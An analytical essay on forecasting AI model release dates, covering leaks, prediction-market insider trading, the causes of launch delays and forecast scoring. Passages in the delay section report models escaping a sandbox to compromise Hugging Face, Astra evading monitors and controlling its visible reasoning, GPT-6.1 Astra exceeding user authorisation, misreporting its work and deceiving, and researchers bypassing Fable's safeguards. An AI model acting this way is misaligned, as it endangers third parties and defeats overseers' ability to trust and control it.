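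A leak from a product is strong evidence of a coming release because it usually means that engineers are already connecting the model to the product, but it gives only a few days' notice. *Market Odds Surge for GPT-5.5 Release Amid Speculation and Leaks* (Miller, 2026) reports that Polymarket's price for a GPT-5.5 announcement by 23 April rose from 64% to 93% within a week, after a leak from OpenAI's programming tool Codex. OpenAI released the model on 23 April. The market for a release by 30 April had already been at 89%, so the leak mainly helped traders narrow down the date within the month.

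Late rumours about GPT-6 were accurate too. On launch day, Franzen (2026) wrote in *'Welcome to the AGI era'* that all the rumours had been true, but OpenAI had already been talking about Astra for a month.

Developers sometimes put an unreleased model on a public comparison site under another name, as OpenAI did with its test chatbots before GPT-4o came out in May 2024. Such a test suggests that a release is near but gives little evidence of what the model will be called. A forecaster who assumed those chatbots were GPT-5 would have predicted its release 15 months too early.

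**New data centres** give the longest notice of a release, because a large site takes many months to build and is visible in satellite images. Some careful forecasters still drew the wrong conclusion from them. In early 2025 a few people reasoned that GPT-5 would need about 2 × 10²⁷ FLOP, roughly 100 times GPT-4's compute, and that OpenAI could not train such a model until it had around 200,000 new chips running. They allowed for installation, four months of pre-training and one month of post-training, and concluded that GPT-5 would be released in November 2025 at the earliest.

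GPT-5 came out in August. The arithmetic was reasonable, but OpenAI didn't need the new chips to train the model. According to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025), OpenAI focused on doing more post-training on a smaller model. A data centre can show when a company will be able to train a model of a certain size, but the company may use the next version number for a smaller model.

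A rival's launch can move a release date, though usually not by much. The background text to Manifold's *Will OpenAI announce a new GPT-5-level model before 1 July 2026?* says OpenAI had planned GPT-5.2 for late December 2025 and brought it forward after Google's Gemini 3 beat GPT-5.1 in tests. It came out on 11 December, so the change was probably two or three weeks. Launches also bunch together. AP News' *OpenAI launches GPT-5, a potential barometer for whether AI hype is justified* (2025) notes that Anthropic released a new version of Claude in the same week as GPT-5. A rival's launch can change a forecast for the next month a lot, but it should hardly change one for the next year.

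### Insiders on release markets

Buck and Anders estimate that the information employees get from working inside an AI company is worth about as much as seeing 2.5 months into the future. This is a personal guess about all information that helps to make AI safer, so it is only loosely relevant to release dates. Still, an employee who has seen the launch calendar has a large advantage in a prediction market on a release date, and there is good evidence that at least one OpenAI employee traded on confidential information.

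OpenAI dismissed an employee for using confidential company information on prediction markets such as Polymarket, according to a February 2026 WIRED report quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI Fires an Employee For Prediction Market Insider Trading*. The company did not name the employee or the events bet on, but said its policies forbid employees to use such information for personal gain. The data company Unusual Whales had flagged 77 suspicious positions in 60 Polymarket accounts on events involving OpenAI, including the release date of GPT-5. In the 40 hours before OpenAI launched its web browser, 13 new accounts bet a total of $309,486 on the right outcome.

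Other cases are more ambiguous. The Information's *Polymarket Bets on OpenAI, Google Raise Insider Trading Suspicions* describes a group of accounts that bet OpenAI would release a new model by 13 December 2025. OpenAI released GPT-5.2 on 11 December, and four of the accounts together made more than $13,000. The bettors could have had inside information, but an outsider who had heard that OpenAI was hurrying to answer Google could have made the same bet.

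A few weeks earlier, traders had expected Google to release Gemini 3.0 Flash within a narrow window. ChainCatcher's *Suspected Google insider leaks the release deadline for Gemini 3.0 Flash* (2025) reported 28 November prices of 9% for a release before 15 December and 91% for one before 31 December. The hazard for the 16 days between those cutoffs was therefore 90%, far higher than any in the GPT-5 ladder. Google released the model on 17 December.

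The largest study of such trading covers far more than AI. In *From Iran to Taylor Swift*, Mitts and Ofir (2026) screened more than 93,000 Polymarket markets from February 2024 to February 2026. They flagged 210,718 account-market pairs as suspicious and estimate the unusual profits at about $143 million. The flagged traders won 69.9% of the time, but the screening itself probably explains part of that success, because profitability was one of the five signs it used. Mitts and Ofir also say they cannot rule out coincidence. About three in ten of the flagged bets still lost, which is a risk for a forecaster who copies such bets.

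In May 2026 the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York announced charges against a Google engineer accused of using the company's confidential data to make about $1.2 million on Polymarket (*Google Employee Charged With Insider Trading*). The announcement does not mention a model release, but Dubach writes in *The Absolute Insider Mess of Prediction Markets* that the same account reportedly also made over $150,000 betting on when Gemini 3.0 would launch. In September the engineer's lawyers asked the court to dismiss the charges, according to Slashdot's *Google Engineer Accused of Polymarket Insider Trading Says He Was Just Gambling* (2026).

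The Information found that more companies were extending their rules on insider trading in shares to cover prediction markets. Gizmodo's *The Great Insider Trading Reckoning Reportedly Hits OpenAI* points out that the markets, by contrast, have courted people with inside knowledge because insiders' bets make prices more accurate.

A sharp price move with no public news behind it is a reason to revisit a forecast, especially if several new accounts are buying. The move is weaker evidence in a thin market, where one confident trader can cause it. The documented bets on OpenAI's products also came only days before launch, so they are little help in forecasting a release six months away. If dismissals and prosecutions deter employees from betting, even prices just before a launch will become less informative.

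## What holds back a finished model

OpenAI released GPT-5.5 about a month after finishing its pre-training, but it held GPT-4 for seven months and o1 for ten. Past lags are a poor guide to the next one because the cause varies and may be safety testing, a shortage of chips or, since 2026, a US government review. Outsiders used to learn the reason only at launch, if at all. In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic began explaining some delays while they were still under way, so outsiders can date several causes fairly closely.

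### Testing before launch: GPT-4

OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and released it on 14 March 2023. The GPT-4 Technical Report describes the company's safety work in between. More than 50 outside experts, in fields such as cybersecurity and biological risks, tried to get harmful answers out of the model, and OpenAI used their findings to improve the model's training and safeguards. By launch, GPT-4 was 82% less likely than GPT-3.5 to respond to requests for forbidden content.

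OpenAI also worried that launching would push competitors to rush and cut corners on safety. It gives this as one reason for spending eight months, by its count, on safety work before launch. Forecasters it consulted expected that waiting another six months would reduce the risk. The lag therefore depended partly on how OpenAI thought its rivals would react, so someone who learned in August 2022 that training was over could not have predicted a March release from that fact alone.

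### Restricted from the start: Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 but did not offer it to the public. It instead gave access to members of Project Glasswing, a cybersecurity partnership that included Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase (Anthropic, 2026). In the model's system card, a published safety assessment, Anthropic said it restricted access because of the large increase in capabilities.

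The company said it did not plan to make this model generally available, but hoped to release others of the same class once it had better safeguards. It planned to try those safeguards first on a less risky Claude Opus model. The software developer Simon Willison, who was not one of the partners, thought the security risks were credible and that giving trusted teams extra time was a reasonable trade-off.

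The public got a model of this class 63 days later, on 9 June, when Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to everyone and Claude Mythos 5 to a small number of partners. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), both use the same underlying model, but Fable has much stronger safeguards. These include classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that block dangerous requests. Anthropic deliberately set them to block many harmless requests too. In the month before launch, Anthropic doubled the number of researchers and engineers working on safeguards.

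Forecasters should have given a high probability to Mythos Preview never becoming generally available, but the first public model with similar abilities appeared after about nine weeks.

### Government review: Fable 5 and GPT-5.6

Fable 5 was on sale for three days. On 12 June the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from both new models. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it shut the models down for everyone.

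The government had learned of a report by Amazon researchers, who had bypassed Fable's safeguards and got it to identify some software flaws. Anthropic complied, but argued in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that other public models could find the same flaws, and that applying this standard across the industry would essentially halt new releases. It then trained a classifier that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. The government lifted the order on 30 June, and access returned the next day, 19 days after the shutdown. A bet that Fable 5 would be available on 30 June would have lost, even though the model had been released three weeks earlier.

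On 24 June, Sam Altman told OpenAI staff that GPT-5.6 would go first to a small group of partners, at the Trump administration's request. SiliconANGLE's *As OpenAI staggers GPT-5.6 rollout for government vetting, it may delay IPO* (2026) reports that he said the government would approve access customer by customer, and that he hoped for a wider release a couple of weeks later.

OpenAI released GPT-5.6 broadly on 9 July, 15 days after that meeting. Altman said the company had made "many changes" after discussions with the administration. But the review was probably only the last part of the wait. Axios' *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool* quotes an outside tester who had been using the model "for months".

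Forecasters now have to allow for government review as a separate stage. Anthropic has promised officials early access to any model that materially advances the frontier in areas relevant to national security. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that the administration briefed some companies on a review process in early August, but that they still did not know how long a review would take. The two cases above suggest two to three weeks, but two cases make a very weak base rate, especially since one of them happened after release.

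### A danger threshold: GPT-6 Astra

In July 2026, OpenAI was running a hacking test when its models broke out of their sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain them. They compromised parts of Hugging Face, a company whose site developers use to share AI models. OpenAI didn't learn of the attack until a week later. Astra was not involved, but some of its training stopped when OpenAI paused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks while it secured its research systems.

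A second problem came from Astra itself. On 7 August, in OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), the company announced that it could not rule out "Critical" cyber capability in the model. The term comes from its Preparedness Framework, a policy first published in December 2023 that ties dangerous capabilities to required precautions. Earlier models had reached only the lower "High" level. A model counts as Critical for cybersecurity if it can do either of these things:

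- Find flaws in many well-protected real-world systems and write working zero-day exploits for them, at every level of severity and without human help. A zero-day exploit is an attack that uses a flaw the software's makers do not yet know about.
- Plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target from start to finish, given only a broad goal.

OpenAI can still release a model rated Critical, but the rating requires stronger safeguards during development and before launch, so the delay lasts until the company judges them good enough. OpenAI paused all internal work on Astra that fell short of its new security rules. It moved tests into isolated environments and put automated monitors on every use of the model as an agent, with staff ready to interrupt risky activity. Eleven days later, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reported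 that a significant number of Astra workloads were still on hold.

OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed the Critical rating on 1 September. Astra had scored 100% on a benchmark of known vulnerabilities, but it might have seen those in training, so OpenAI built a new test from 20 serious flaws made public more recently in V8, the program that runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser. Astra did far better on it than GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's best public model at the time, and used two previously unknown flaws. In expert-led tests, it built an attack that took over a computer when a protected browser opened a single file.

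The same post said the safeguards were sufficient for release. In a test that tried to trick the models into giving forbidden hacking help, Astra refused 91.5% of requests and Sol refused 59%. OpenAI also built a test, based on the Hugging Face incident, in which a model could attack the surrounding systems instead of solving its task. Without its usual safeguards, Sol tried this in 56% of runs and Astra in none.

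Release began on 3 September, 27 days after the first notice, with some problems still unsolved. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published that day, reported that Astra could sometimes evade its monitors when testers told it to, and was better than Sol at controlling what it wrote in its visible reasoning.

The true delay is harder to determine because OpenAI had not published an earlier release date. *OpenAI to limit access to Astra model’s advanced cyber features* (Forlini, 2026) quotes a spokesperson who would say only that Astra was late by "a certain number of weeks". A week into the wait, Polymarket traders still put the chance of a public release by mid-September below 50%.

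OpenAI said on 18 August that its largest planned reinforcement learning run was on hold. The large runs it held back longest were for future versions of Astra, so the pause did not mean that the first version was far from finished. OpenAI restarted the largest run on 28 August and released the first Astra six days later. mtslive notes in *OpenAI Paces the Frontier* that the company had held back trained models before, including GPT-2 and GPT-4, but had never paused training over safety. It is worth finding out which model a paused run is for before changing a release forecast.

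Some of the work done for Astra, such as the isolated test environments, should carry over to later models, so the delay for the next Critical model may be shorter. The rules could also change. OpenAI plans to revise its framework, and in February 2026 Anthropic weakened its commitment to pause training. Anthropic reasoned that the world could become less safe if one developer paused while less careful ones continued.

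Four days before OpenAI described its pause that August, Anthropic said its most capable models would not need one if it followed the safeguards in its 186-page report, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Companies with similar capabilities therefore need not have similar delays.

### Cancelled, not delayed: GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had scrapped GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October, and the company confirmed it the same day. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) and *OpenAI cancels October launch of GPT-6.1 Astra after failed safety tests* (Stanciuc, 2026) both quote Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems.

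Jain said the model was less lazy than its predecessor but did not stay within what users had authorised or report properly on its work. According to the Journal article quoted in *GPT-6.1 delayed, DevDay expectations* (Reece, 2026), the model would also push ahead without asking permission, and sometimes used outside tools even when that might be unsafe. It was also more deceptive than GPT-6 Astra.

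The word "delayed" in Reece's headline about GPT-6.1 is wrong in two ways. First, OpenAI dropped GPT-6.1 Astra rather than postponing it, and moved the safety effort to its successors. Second, OpenAI dropped only that version. GPT-6.1 Sol began rolling out the day after the news, and GPT-6.1 Terra followed (Keverenge, 2026, *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, but not everyone is sold*).

OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November. Users who had expected a better Astra in October waited 17 to 47 days longer, depending on which day OpenAI had in mind. OpenAI reported that the new model scored 5.2 points higher than GPT-6 Astra on a test of professional work, at less than a third of the cost (Rojas, 2026, *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models*). The cancellation set back one model, but the series was improving again seven weeks later.

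### Chips, running costs and rivals

A company also needs enough chips (GPUs) to run a model for its customers. When OpenAI launched GPT-4.5 in February 2025, only developers and Pro subscribers got it. Altman wrote on X that the company was "out of GPUs" and would add tens of thousands the following week. OpenAI began rolling the model out to Plus subscribers on 5 March, six days after launch.

GPT-4.5 was also expensive to run, which shortened the time it was available. When OpenAI announced the model, it described it as very large and compute-intensive, and said it was still deciding whether to offer it to developers in the long term. In April OpenAI told developers it would withdraw the model in July because the cheaper GPT-4.1 gave similar or better results on many tasks. High running costs may also prevent some models from being released, but companies have little reason to announce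 this, so outsiders probably miss most such cases.

Safety measures also increase the computing power needed to run a model. OpenAI estimated in August 2026 that monitoring its research models took about 20% as much computing power as the activity it monitored, though the figure varied a lot between workloads. It set up a similar system for Astra's public version whenever the model uses tools. If the ratio were the same for that system, a fixed number of chips could handle about a sixth less tool-using work.

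Competition can also speed up a release. OpenAI reportedly brought GPT-5.2 forward in response to Google's Gemini 3, and Fortune (2025) presented the launch as an attempt to silence concerns that OpenAI was falling behind. Executives said the company had worked on GPT-5.2 for many months and had not built it specifically to respond to Gemini 3, according to Briefly's *OpenAI updates ChatGPT after "Code Red" scramble*. Both accounts can be true, since a company can bring a launch forward by a few weeks only if the model is nearly ready.

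### The cases compared

| Cause | Model | Observed length | Public evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety testing | GPT-4 | About 7 months from end of training to release | OpenAI's report, published at launch |
| Deliberate restriction | Claude Mythos Preview | No public release planned; similar public model after 63 days | Anthropic's announcements |
| Government order | Claude Fable 5 | 19 days offline, after release | Anthropic's dated statements |
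| Government review | GPT-5.6 | 15 days from Altman's staff meeting to broad release | Press reports of the meeting; Altman's later remarks |
| Danger threshold | GPT-6 Astra | 27 days from first notice to release | Four OpenAI posts, three of them before release |
| Failed alignment tests | GPT-6.1 Astra | Cancelled; next Astra 17 to 47 days after the planned date | Wall Street Journal report, confirmed by OpenAI |
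| Scarce chips | GPT-4.5 | 6 days between Pro and Plus access | Altman's post on launch day |
| Rival's launch | GPT-5.2 | About 2 to 3 weeks early | Press reports; OpenAI partly disputed the motive |

Most of these figures only approximate the delay from each cause, because companies rarely publish the date on which they would otherwise have released the model. Astra's 27 days include testing that OpenAI would have done anyway and probably leave out most of the two-week pause after the Hugging Face incident.

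The 2026 delays were all much shorter than GPT-4's seven months, but these figures cover only the part of the wait that became public, and they come from a few months at two companies. When a safety or government delay is newly announced for a model that is otherwise ready, two to four weeks seems a reasonable first guess, with a substantial chance that the model never appears under its expected name.

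### How far to trust a stated reason

A company that says its model is too good at hacking to release yet is also advertising the model. Forlini reports that OpenAI sells its models for defence against cyberattacks and regards these sales as a critical source of revenue. OpenAI and Anthropic were both reportedly preparing to go public when the Astra delay began. Fortune (2026) described them as competing to look the most attentive to safety while trying not to slow down so much that they lose customers.

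Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Fathom, described two other motives for OpenAI's pause to Axios. He said the company was making a legitimate effort to avoid releasing misaligned models, and that even more of its researchers would have left without a pause.

OpenAI's statements also leave it unclear how much of the Astra delay came from the model's abilities and how much from a security failure involving other models. The first explanation is much more flattering to OpenAI. On 18 August the company told reporters that its new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically", according to a separate report in Fortune (2026). Two weeks later its spokesperson said the first cause of the delay was the pause after Hugging Face. These statements don't strictly contradict each other, because one is about safeguards and the other about the schedule.

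Still, there are decent reasons to believe the danger threshold mattered. OpenAI had written the rule almost three years earlier, before it had any such model to promote. It was reporting the two previously unknown flaws to the software's maintainers, who could check them. Outsiders could test Astra within a month, so a large exaggeration would soon have embarrassed the company. A White House official confirmed that OpenAI had told the administration about the delay, which is evidence that the delay was real but not of its cause.

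OpenAI's explanation for cancelling GPT-6.1 Astra is easier to believe because it is unflattering. On the eve of its annual developer conference, the company admitted that the new model was more deceptive than the old one. Reece suspected that OpenAI had arranged the article to lower expectations for the event. That may be right, but it would explain only the timing of the news, not the decision to cancel. GPT-6.1 Astra may also have been only slightly better than its predecessor, in which case OpenAI would have lost little by cancelling it. Outsiders can't rule that out, and it matters to anyone who wants to infer a plateau from the cancellation.

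A company's sincerity matters less for predicting a release date than the work it still has to do. Altman gave a rough date for GPT-5.6, and OpenAI met it. For Astra, OpenAI said only that it would not release the model until it judged the safeguards good enough. Freedman expected the length of such efforts to depend on market pressure and on how hard it is to verify a model's alignment internally. Outsiders can follow market pressure fairly well, but they usually learn the results of alignment tests only when the company chooses to disclose them.

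## How forecasts of GPT-4, GPT-5 and GPT-6 turned out

Long before each release, Metaculus users predicted that GPT-4 would come out seven months earlier than it did, GPT-5 eleven months earlier, and GPT-6 six to nine months later. All three release dates fell outside the range to which they had given a 50% chance. Forecasts from the last few months before a release were much better.

The early GPT-5 figure comes from Metaculus' *When will GPT5 be announced?* (2023), which asked for the same date as H559's main question, conditional on whether a deepfake attempt made major news in 2023. That condition has almost nothing to do with OpenAI's schedule, and this version closed on 31 December 2023, so it records a forecast made 19 months before the release. The main question stayed open until the release, so its final median doesn't show what people believed in 2023. The market prices for July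 and August 2026 come from 商傳媒's *OpenAI新AI模型數週內問世？* (2026), a Taiwanese news article.

The bracketed dates in the table run from the lower to the upper quartile, meaning that forecasters gave a 25% chance to an earlier date and a 25% chance to a later one.

| Model and release date | Forecast made | Source | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, 14 March 2023 | June to September 2021 | Barnett, 37 forecasters | 21 August 2022 (5 April to 26 November 2022) | Release 205 days after the median |
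| | Final, March 2023 | dschwarz, 129 forecasters | 18 March 2023 | Release 4 days before the median |
| GPT-5, 7 August 2025 | Final, 2023 | RAND Forecasting Initiative | 2% for release in 2023 | No release in 2023 |
| | End of 2023 | Metaculus | 25 August 2024 (18 May 2024 to 10 February 2025) | Release 347 days after the median |
| | September 2024 | Manifold | 62% before March 2025 | No release by then |
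| | Late December 2024 | H559, 996 forecasters | 5 July 2025 (1 May to 30 September 2025) | Release 33 days after the median |
| | April 2025 | Manifold | 70% before September 2025 | Released in time |
| | Final, August 2025 | H559, 1,229 forecasters | 14 August 2025 (30 July to 12 September 2025) | Release 7 days before the median |
| GPT-6, 3 September 2026 | September to November 2025 | exmateriae, 15 to 18 forecasters | Medians from 9 March to 27 May 2027 | Release 187 to 266 days before the median |
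| | July 2026 | 商傳媒 | About 78% for "GPT-6" by 30 September | Released in time |
| | 19 August 2026 | 商傳媒 | About 72% for Astra by 30 September | Released in time |

### GPT-4: a one-in-four miss

Barnett's question was open for less than eleven weeks and closed to forecasts on 1 September 2021, 18 months before OpenAI announced GPT-4. The announcement came 108 days after the forecast's upper quartile. A well-calibrated forecaster should see outcomes later than the upper quartile a quarter of the time, even without the voiding rule, which probably made this forecast's median earlier.

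The final median on the question that replaced it was only four days late, and Metaculus' *In 2023 will OpenAI release GPT-4?* finished at 99.9%, with 151 forecasters. Both figures date from just before the questions resolved, when anyone following the news had far more information than the 37 forecasters had in 2021.

### GPT-5: a date that kept moving

In 2023, there were rumours that GPT-5 was very close. The *‘GPT-5’ directory*, a reading list on the writer Gwern's website, includes an item from that year headed "GPT-5 Scheduled To Complete Training December".

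Forecasters mostly didn't expect GPT-5 in 2023. A forum comment, *I don’t believe you that anyone was talking in late 2023*, collects the old market prices. The implied chance never rose above 13%, and it fell to between 2% and 7% in the last three months of the year.

*INFER forecasters* (Frick, 2023) records some of the reasoning behind such numbers. The forecast on INFER, now the RAND Forecasting Initiative, was 4% that May. One forecaster, ctsats, listed the gaps between earlier generations, noted how expensive GPT-5 would be, and gave it a 1% chance. Another, heim, pointed out that computing power used for training can't serve paying customers in the meantime, so training gives up immediate revenue from ChatGPT for an uncertain return.

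The question was also fairly easy. Sam Altman had told the US Congress that month that OpenAI was not training GPT-5 and had no plans to start within six months. He had said something similar in April. *Mantic Monday 4/24/23* (2023), an Astral Codex Ten blog post on forecasting, reported that a Manifold price dropped in response, though traders still didn't seem to expect a long break.

The best forecast in Frick's article came from the journalist Timothy Lee, who thought it "very possible" that GPT-5 would take two to three years. OpenAI released it a little over 26 months later.

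By the end of 2023 most forecasters expected a much earlier release than Lee did. The Metaculus median was August 2024. The forum comment gives a market median of September 2024 and a 76% chance of release before 2025. Altman's testimony was a reason to expect a later date. If OpenAI started training no earlier than November 2023, a release in August 2024 left at most nine months for pre-training and all the work after it. For GPT-4, the work after pre-training had taken seven months.

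Press reports in 2024 pointed to an even earlier date, that summer. Manifold's *Will OpenAI release GPT-5 this summer (2024) as BusinessInsider claims?* quotes one in which a chief executive who had seen a demonstration called the model "materially better". According to the same report, OpenAI was still training GPT-5, and safety testing with no fixed end date would follow. These caveats proved more useful than the headline, since GPT-5 did not come out that summer.

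The expected date then began to slip. In September 2024, traders on Manifold gave a 62% chance of release before March 2025. Their estimate fell to 28% on 29 November and 15% on 15 December. The median forecast release date was about eight months away at the start of 2024, still five months away in September and, on Metaculus, more than six months away in late December.

Forecast dates normally slip somewhat as months pass without a release, so slippage alone doesn't prove bias. The December median of 5 July 2025 was a good forecast, since the release came only a month later, well inside the quartiles.

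In April 2025, Manifold's month-by-month prices implied a median release date for GPT-5 in the first week of August, which was almost exactly right. This was partly luck, since May was then the most likely month in Manifold's market on the exact month, and August was at only 10%.

The final median Metaculus forecast for GPT-5's release was a week late. When the question resolved on 7 August, the combined forecast still gave a 25% chance to dates before 30 July, all of which had passed, probably because many of the 1,229 forecasters had not updated their forecasts. Removing those dates and rescaling the rest moves the median to about 28 August, three weeks after the release, so the outdated forecasts made the crowd look more accurate than it was.

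lbiii's question on public access shows the same thing on a smaller scale, with a median of 12 August and a lower quartile of 3 August. Metaculus' *Will OpenAI announce a GPT-5 AI model in 2025?* (2025) ended at 99.9%, but it resolved a day after the launch, so some of its 393 forecasters may simply have been entering a known answer.

### GPT-6: too late on Metaculus, close on the markets

exmateriae opened the GPT-6 question on 22 August 2025, two weeks after GPT-5 came out. Few people answered it. During the autumn the median moved from early May 2027 to 9 March with 16 forecasters, to 27 May with 17, as H559's page showed, and back to 19 March with 18. The earliest of the four lower quartiles was 24 September 2026, three weeks after OpenAI launched the model. At every one of these points, the forecasters gave what actually happened less than a 25% chance.

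Traders did better in 2026, with more information. Orrery's *Will GPT-6 be released by September 30, 2026?* shows a Polymarket price of 57% on 25 April, down about 20 points in a week. The fall makes sense because OpenAI had released its new model two days earlier as GPT-5.5, which didn't count as GPT-6. But trading on the contract totaled only $141 that day, so even a modest bet could have moved the price.

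In July the price for the release of GPT-6 by 30 September reached about 78%. On 19 August, after OpenAI had announced the safety delay, the price for the release of Astra under any name was 72%. 商傳媒 describes this as a slight fall, but the comparison is misleading because the July price covered only a model called GPT-6.

The contracts for each event show a bigger change. In mid-August, Polymarket's contract on GPT-6 being released by 30 September stood at 43%, down more than 13 points in a day. Its Astra contract for the same deadline stood at 78% around the same time. Traders still thought the model would probably be out by the end of September, but they had become much less sure that OpenAI would call it GPT-6.

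Myriad, another prediction market, had the best forecast of the week. According to 商傳媒, it put the chance of a release between 31 August and 6 September at about 39%.

The name was still in doubt the day before the launch. *GPT-6 Release Date Odds* (Hari, 2026) compared two sets of contracts on Kalshi, a regulated American exchange. On the afternoon of 2 September, contracts on the release of Astra before October cost 98 to 99 cents, and contracts on the release of a model called "GPT-6 or greater" before October cost 87 to 89 cents. Dividing the second price by the first gives an 89% chance that OpenAI would use the number 6.

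That morning, the bid for the same GPT-6 contract had fallen to 19 cents. At around 12:30 Eastern time, it jumped above 80 cents within minutes. Hari could find no OpenAI statement that explained the jump. According to the last report on the name, from late July, OpenAI was undecided between GPT-6 and something like GPT-5.7. A leak or a few large buyers acting on a hunch could explain the jump.

Hari also gave six AI models the rules and the public record, but no market prices. Their median estimates were an 83.5% chance that Astra would be released before October and a 39% chance that it would be called GPT-6. The low estimate for the name was reasonable, because OpenAI had published five statements about Astra without using the number. The next day OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra. The market was right about the name, although at 11 that morning its prices had implied that the model would not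 be called GPT-6.

Traders were slightly too confident about the day. Polymarket had Astra by 3 September at 85.5%, but public access began only the next day.

### Why the dates were wrong

Any single explanation has trouble here, because the errors on GPT-5 and GPT-6 go in opposite directions.

One possibility is anchoring, in which people start from a number they have in mind and adjust it too little. The obvious anchor is the last gap between generations. The table compares that gap, in months, with the one implied by the early Metaculus median for each model.

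| Model | Last gap | Gap forecasters expected | Actual gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 15 | 27 | 34 |
| GPT-5 | 34 | 17 | 29 |
| GPT-6 | 29 | 19 to 22 | 13 |

Forecasters did not assume that the next gap between releases would match the last one. In 2021 they expected a wait almost twice as long as the previous one, and in 2023 they expected a wait half as long. Assuming an equal gap would have given dates 19 months too early for GPT-4, 5 months too late for GPT-5 and 16 months too late for GPT-6. The average error would have been 13 months, compared with 8 to 9 months for the Metaculus users.

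Each time, people expected a gap of between a year and a half and a little over two years, but the real gaps varied much more. A middling guess is sensible when nobody knows, but it will be too early if the gap is long and too late if it is short. This explains the pattern of errors without assuming that forecasters were consistently optimistic or pessimistic. The 22-month base rate has the same weakness.

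Small crowds explain only part of the forecast errors. So few people forecast GPT-6 that the median moved by more than two months each time the number of forecasters rose by one in October and November. This noise should have made some medians too early and others too late, but all four were at least six months too late. The early error on GPT-5 doesn't look like noise either, since the Metaculus median and the separate market median were within weeks of each other. A larger crowd would have made the forecasts steadier, but probably not much more accurate.

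**Naming** matters more. If OpenAI had used the name GPT-5 for the model it released as GPT-4.5 on 27 February 2025, the Metaculus median from the end of 2023 would have been 186 days too early instead of 347. Naming therefore accounts for at most about half of the 347-day error. The release would still have come 17 days after the upper quartile on Metaculus. Manifold gave a 62% chance of a release before March 2025, and the release would have met that deadline with a day to spare.

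If OpenAI had named its August 2026 model GPT-5.7 instead of GPT-6, the forecasts that GPT-6 would arrive in spring 2027 could still have come true. The forecasters might then have looked well informed, even though their beliefs about the technology would have been the same.

Faster releases are a plausible reason GPT-6 arrived early, since OpenAI was releasing major models much more often by 2026. But its releases were also speeding up while GPT-5 was running late. And as Hari points out, OpenAI had earlier chances to move to a new number but named those models GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6. More frequent releases give OpenAI more chances to use the next number, but it still has to decide to use it.

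### How to score a date forecast

An error in days is easy to understand, but it takes no account of how confident the forecaster was. The Brier score does. For a yes/no question it is

Brier score = (p − o)²

Here p is the probability the forecaster gave, and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A score of 0 is perfect, 1 is the worst possible, and a forecast of 50% always scores 0.25.

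A date forecast can be turned into a series of yes/no questions, one for each deadline. Manifold's April 2025 prices covered ten deadlines for GPT-5, from "before May 2025" to "before February 2026". OpenAI released the model in August, so the right answer was no for the first four deadlines and yes for the other six. The price for "before August" was 46%, which is an error of 0.46. The price for "before September" was 70%, an error of 0.30. Squaring all ten errors and taking the average gives

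(0.01² + 0.10² + 0.31² + 0.46² + 0.30² + 0.16² + 0.10² + 0.09² + 0.09² + 0.05²) / 10 = 0.046

The exact-month market from the same time scores about 0.10 on the same deadlines, after removing the months that had already passed and rescaling the probabilities of the rest. It did worse because it put too much probability on May, June and July.

These averages depend on the choice of deadlines. Adding "before 2030" would improve almost anyone's score, so scores are comparable only for forecasts on the same deadlines.

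The log score, which is simpler for a market on months, is the natural logarithm of the probability given to the correct month, and zero is again perfect. The ten-deadline series implied 24% for August, which scores −1.43. The exact-month market gave August 10%, which scores −2.30, only slightly better than the −2.48 from spreading the probability evenly over twelve months.

A forecaster who favoured July gets some credit for being close under a Brier score taken over many deadlines, but none under the log score. The log score also has no limit on its penalty for false certainty, so anyone who gave August a probability of zero would have scored minus infinity.

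A forecast's score also depends on when it is scored. On 2 September 2026, Kalshi's price for a GPT-6 release before October would have had a Brier score of 0.66 at 11 a.m. and 0.01 at 3 p.m. Hari's AI models, at 32% for the same contract, scored 0.46.

Metaculus deals with this by averaging a log-type score over the time a question is open, so early forecasts count too. Its baseline score compares the crowd's forecast with one spread evenly over the permitted dates, which would get about 0. The crowd scored 7.0 on H559's GPT-5 question, only slightly better than an even spread, even though its final median missed by just a week. It scored −3.1 on the version that closed in 2023, slightly worse than an even spread, and 11.6 on lbiii's question, which opened a year later than H559's.

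The peer score, which compares the crowd with individual forecasters, was much higher, at 59.2 for H559's question. The combined forecast was much better than the average participant's but only slightly better than a forecast expressing no opinion.

The GPT-4 yes/no question had a baseline score of only 17.0, even though the forecast ended at 99.9%. The score is probably low because Metaculus spread it over the question's planned length, and GPT-4 came out in March, before that period ended.

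Astral Codex Ten reports that Metaculus had an average Brier score of 0.160 on AI questions in general, while a simple rule based on how often past questions had resolved yes would have scored 0.248. That is a real advantage, though smaller than on other subjects. It also reports a comparison of 64 questions on varied topics, in which Metaculus averaged 0.084 and Manifold 0.107. Metaculus had more forecasters on those questions, however, so its better score may not be due to its method.

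### Why three releases cannot show calibration

Forecasters are calibrated if the things they call 70% likely happen about 70% of the time, so about half of the date ranges they give a 50% chance should contain the true date. None of the early Metaculus ranges for GPT-4, GPT-5 and GPT-6 contained the true date.

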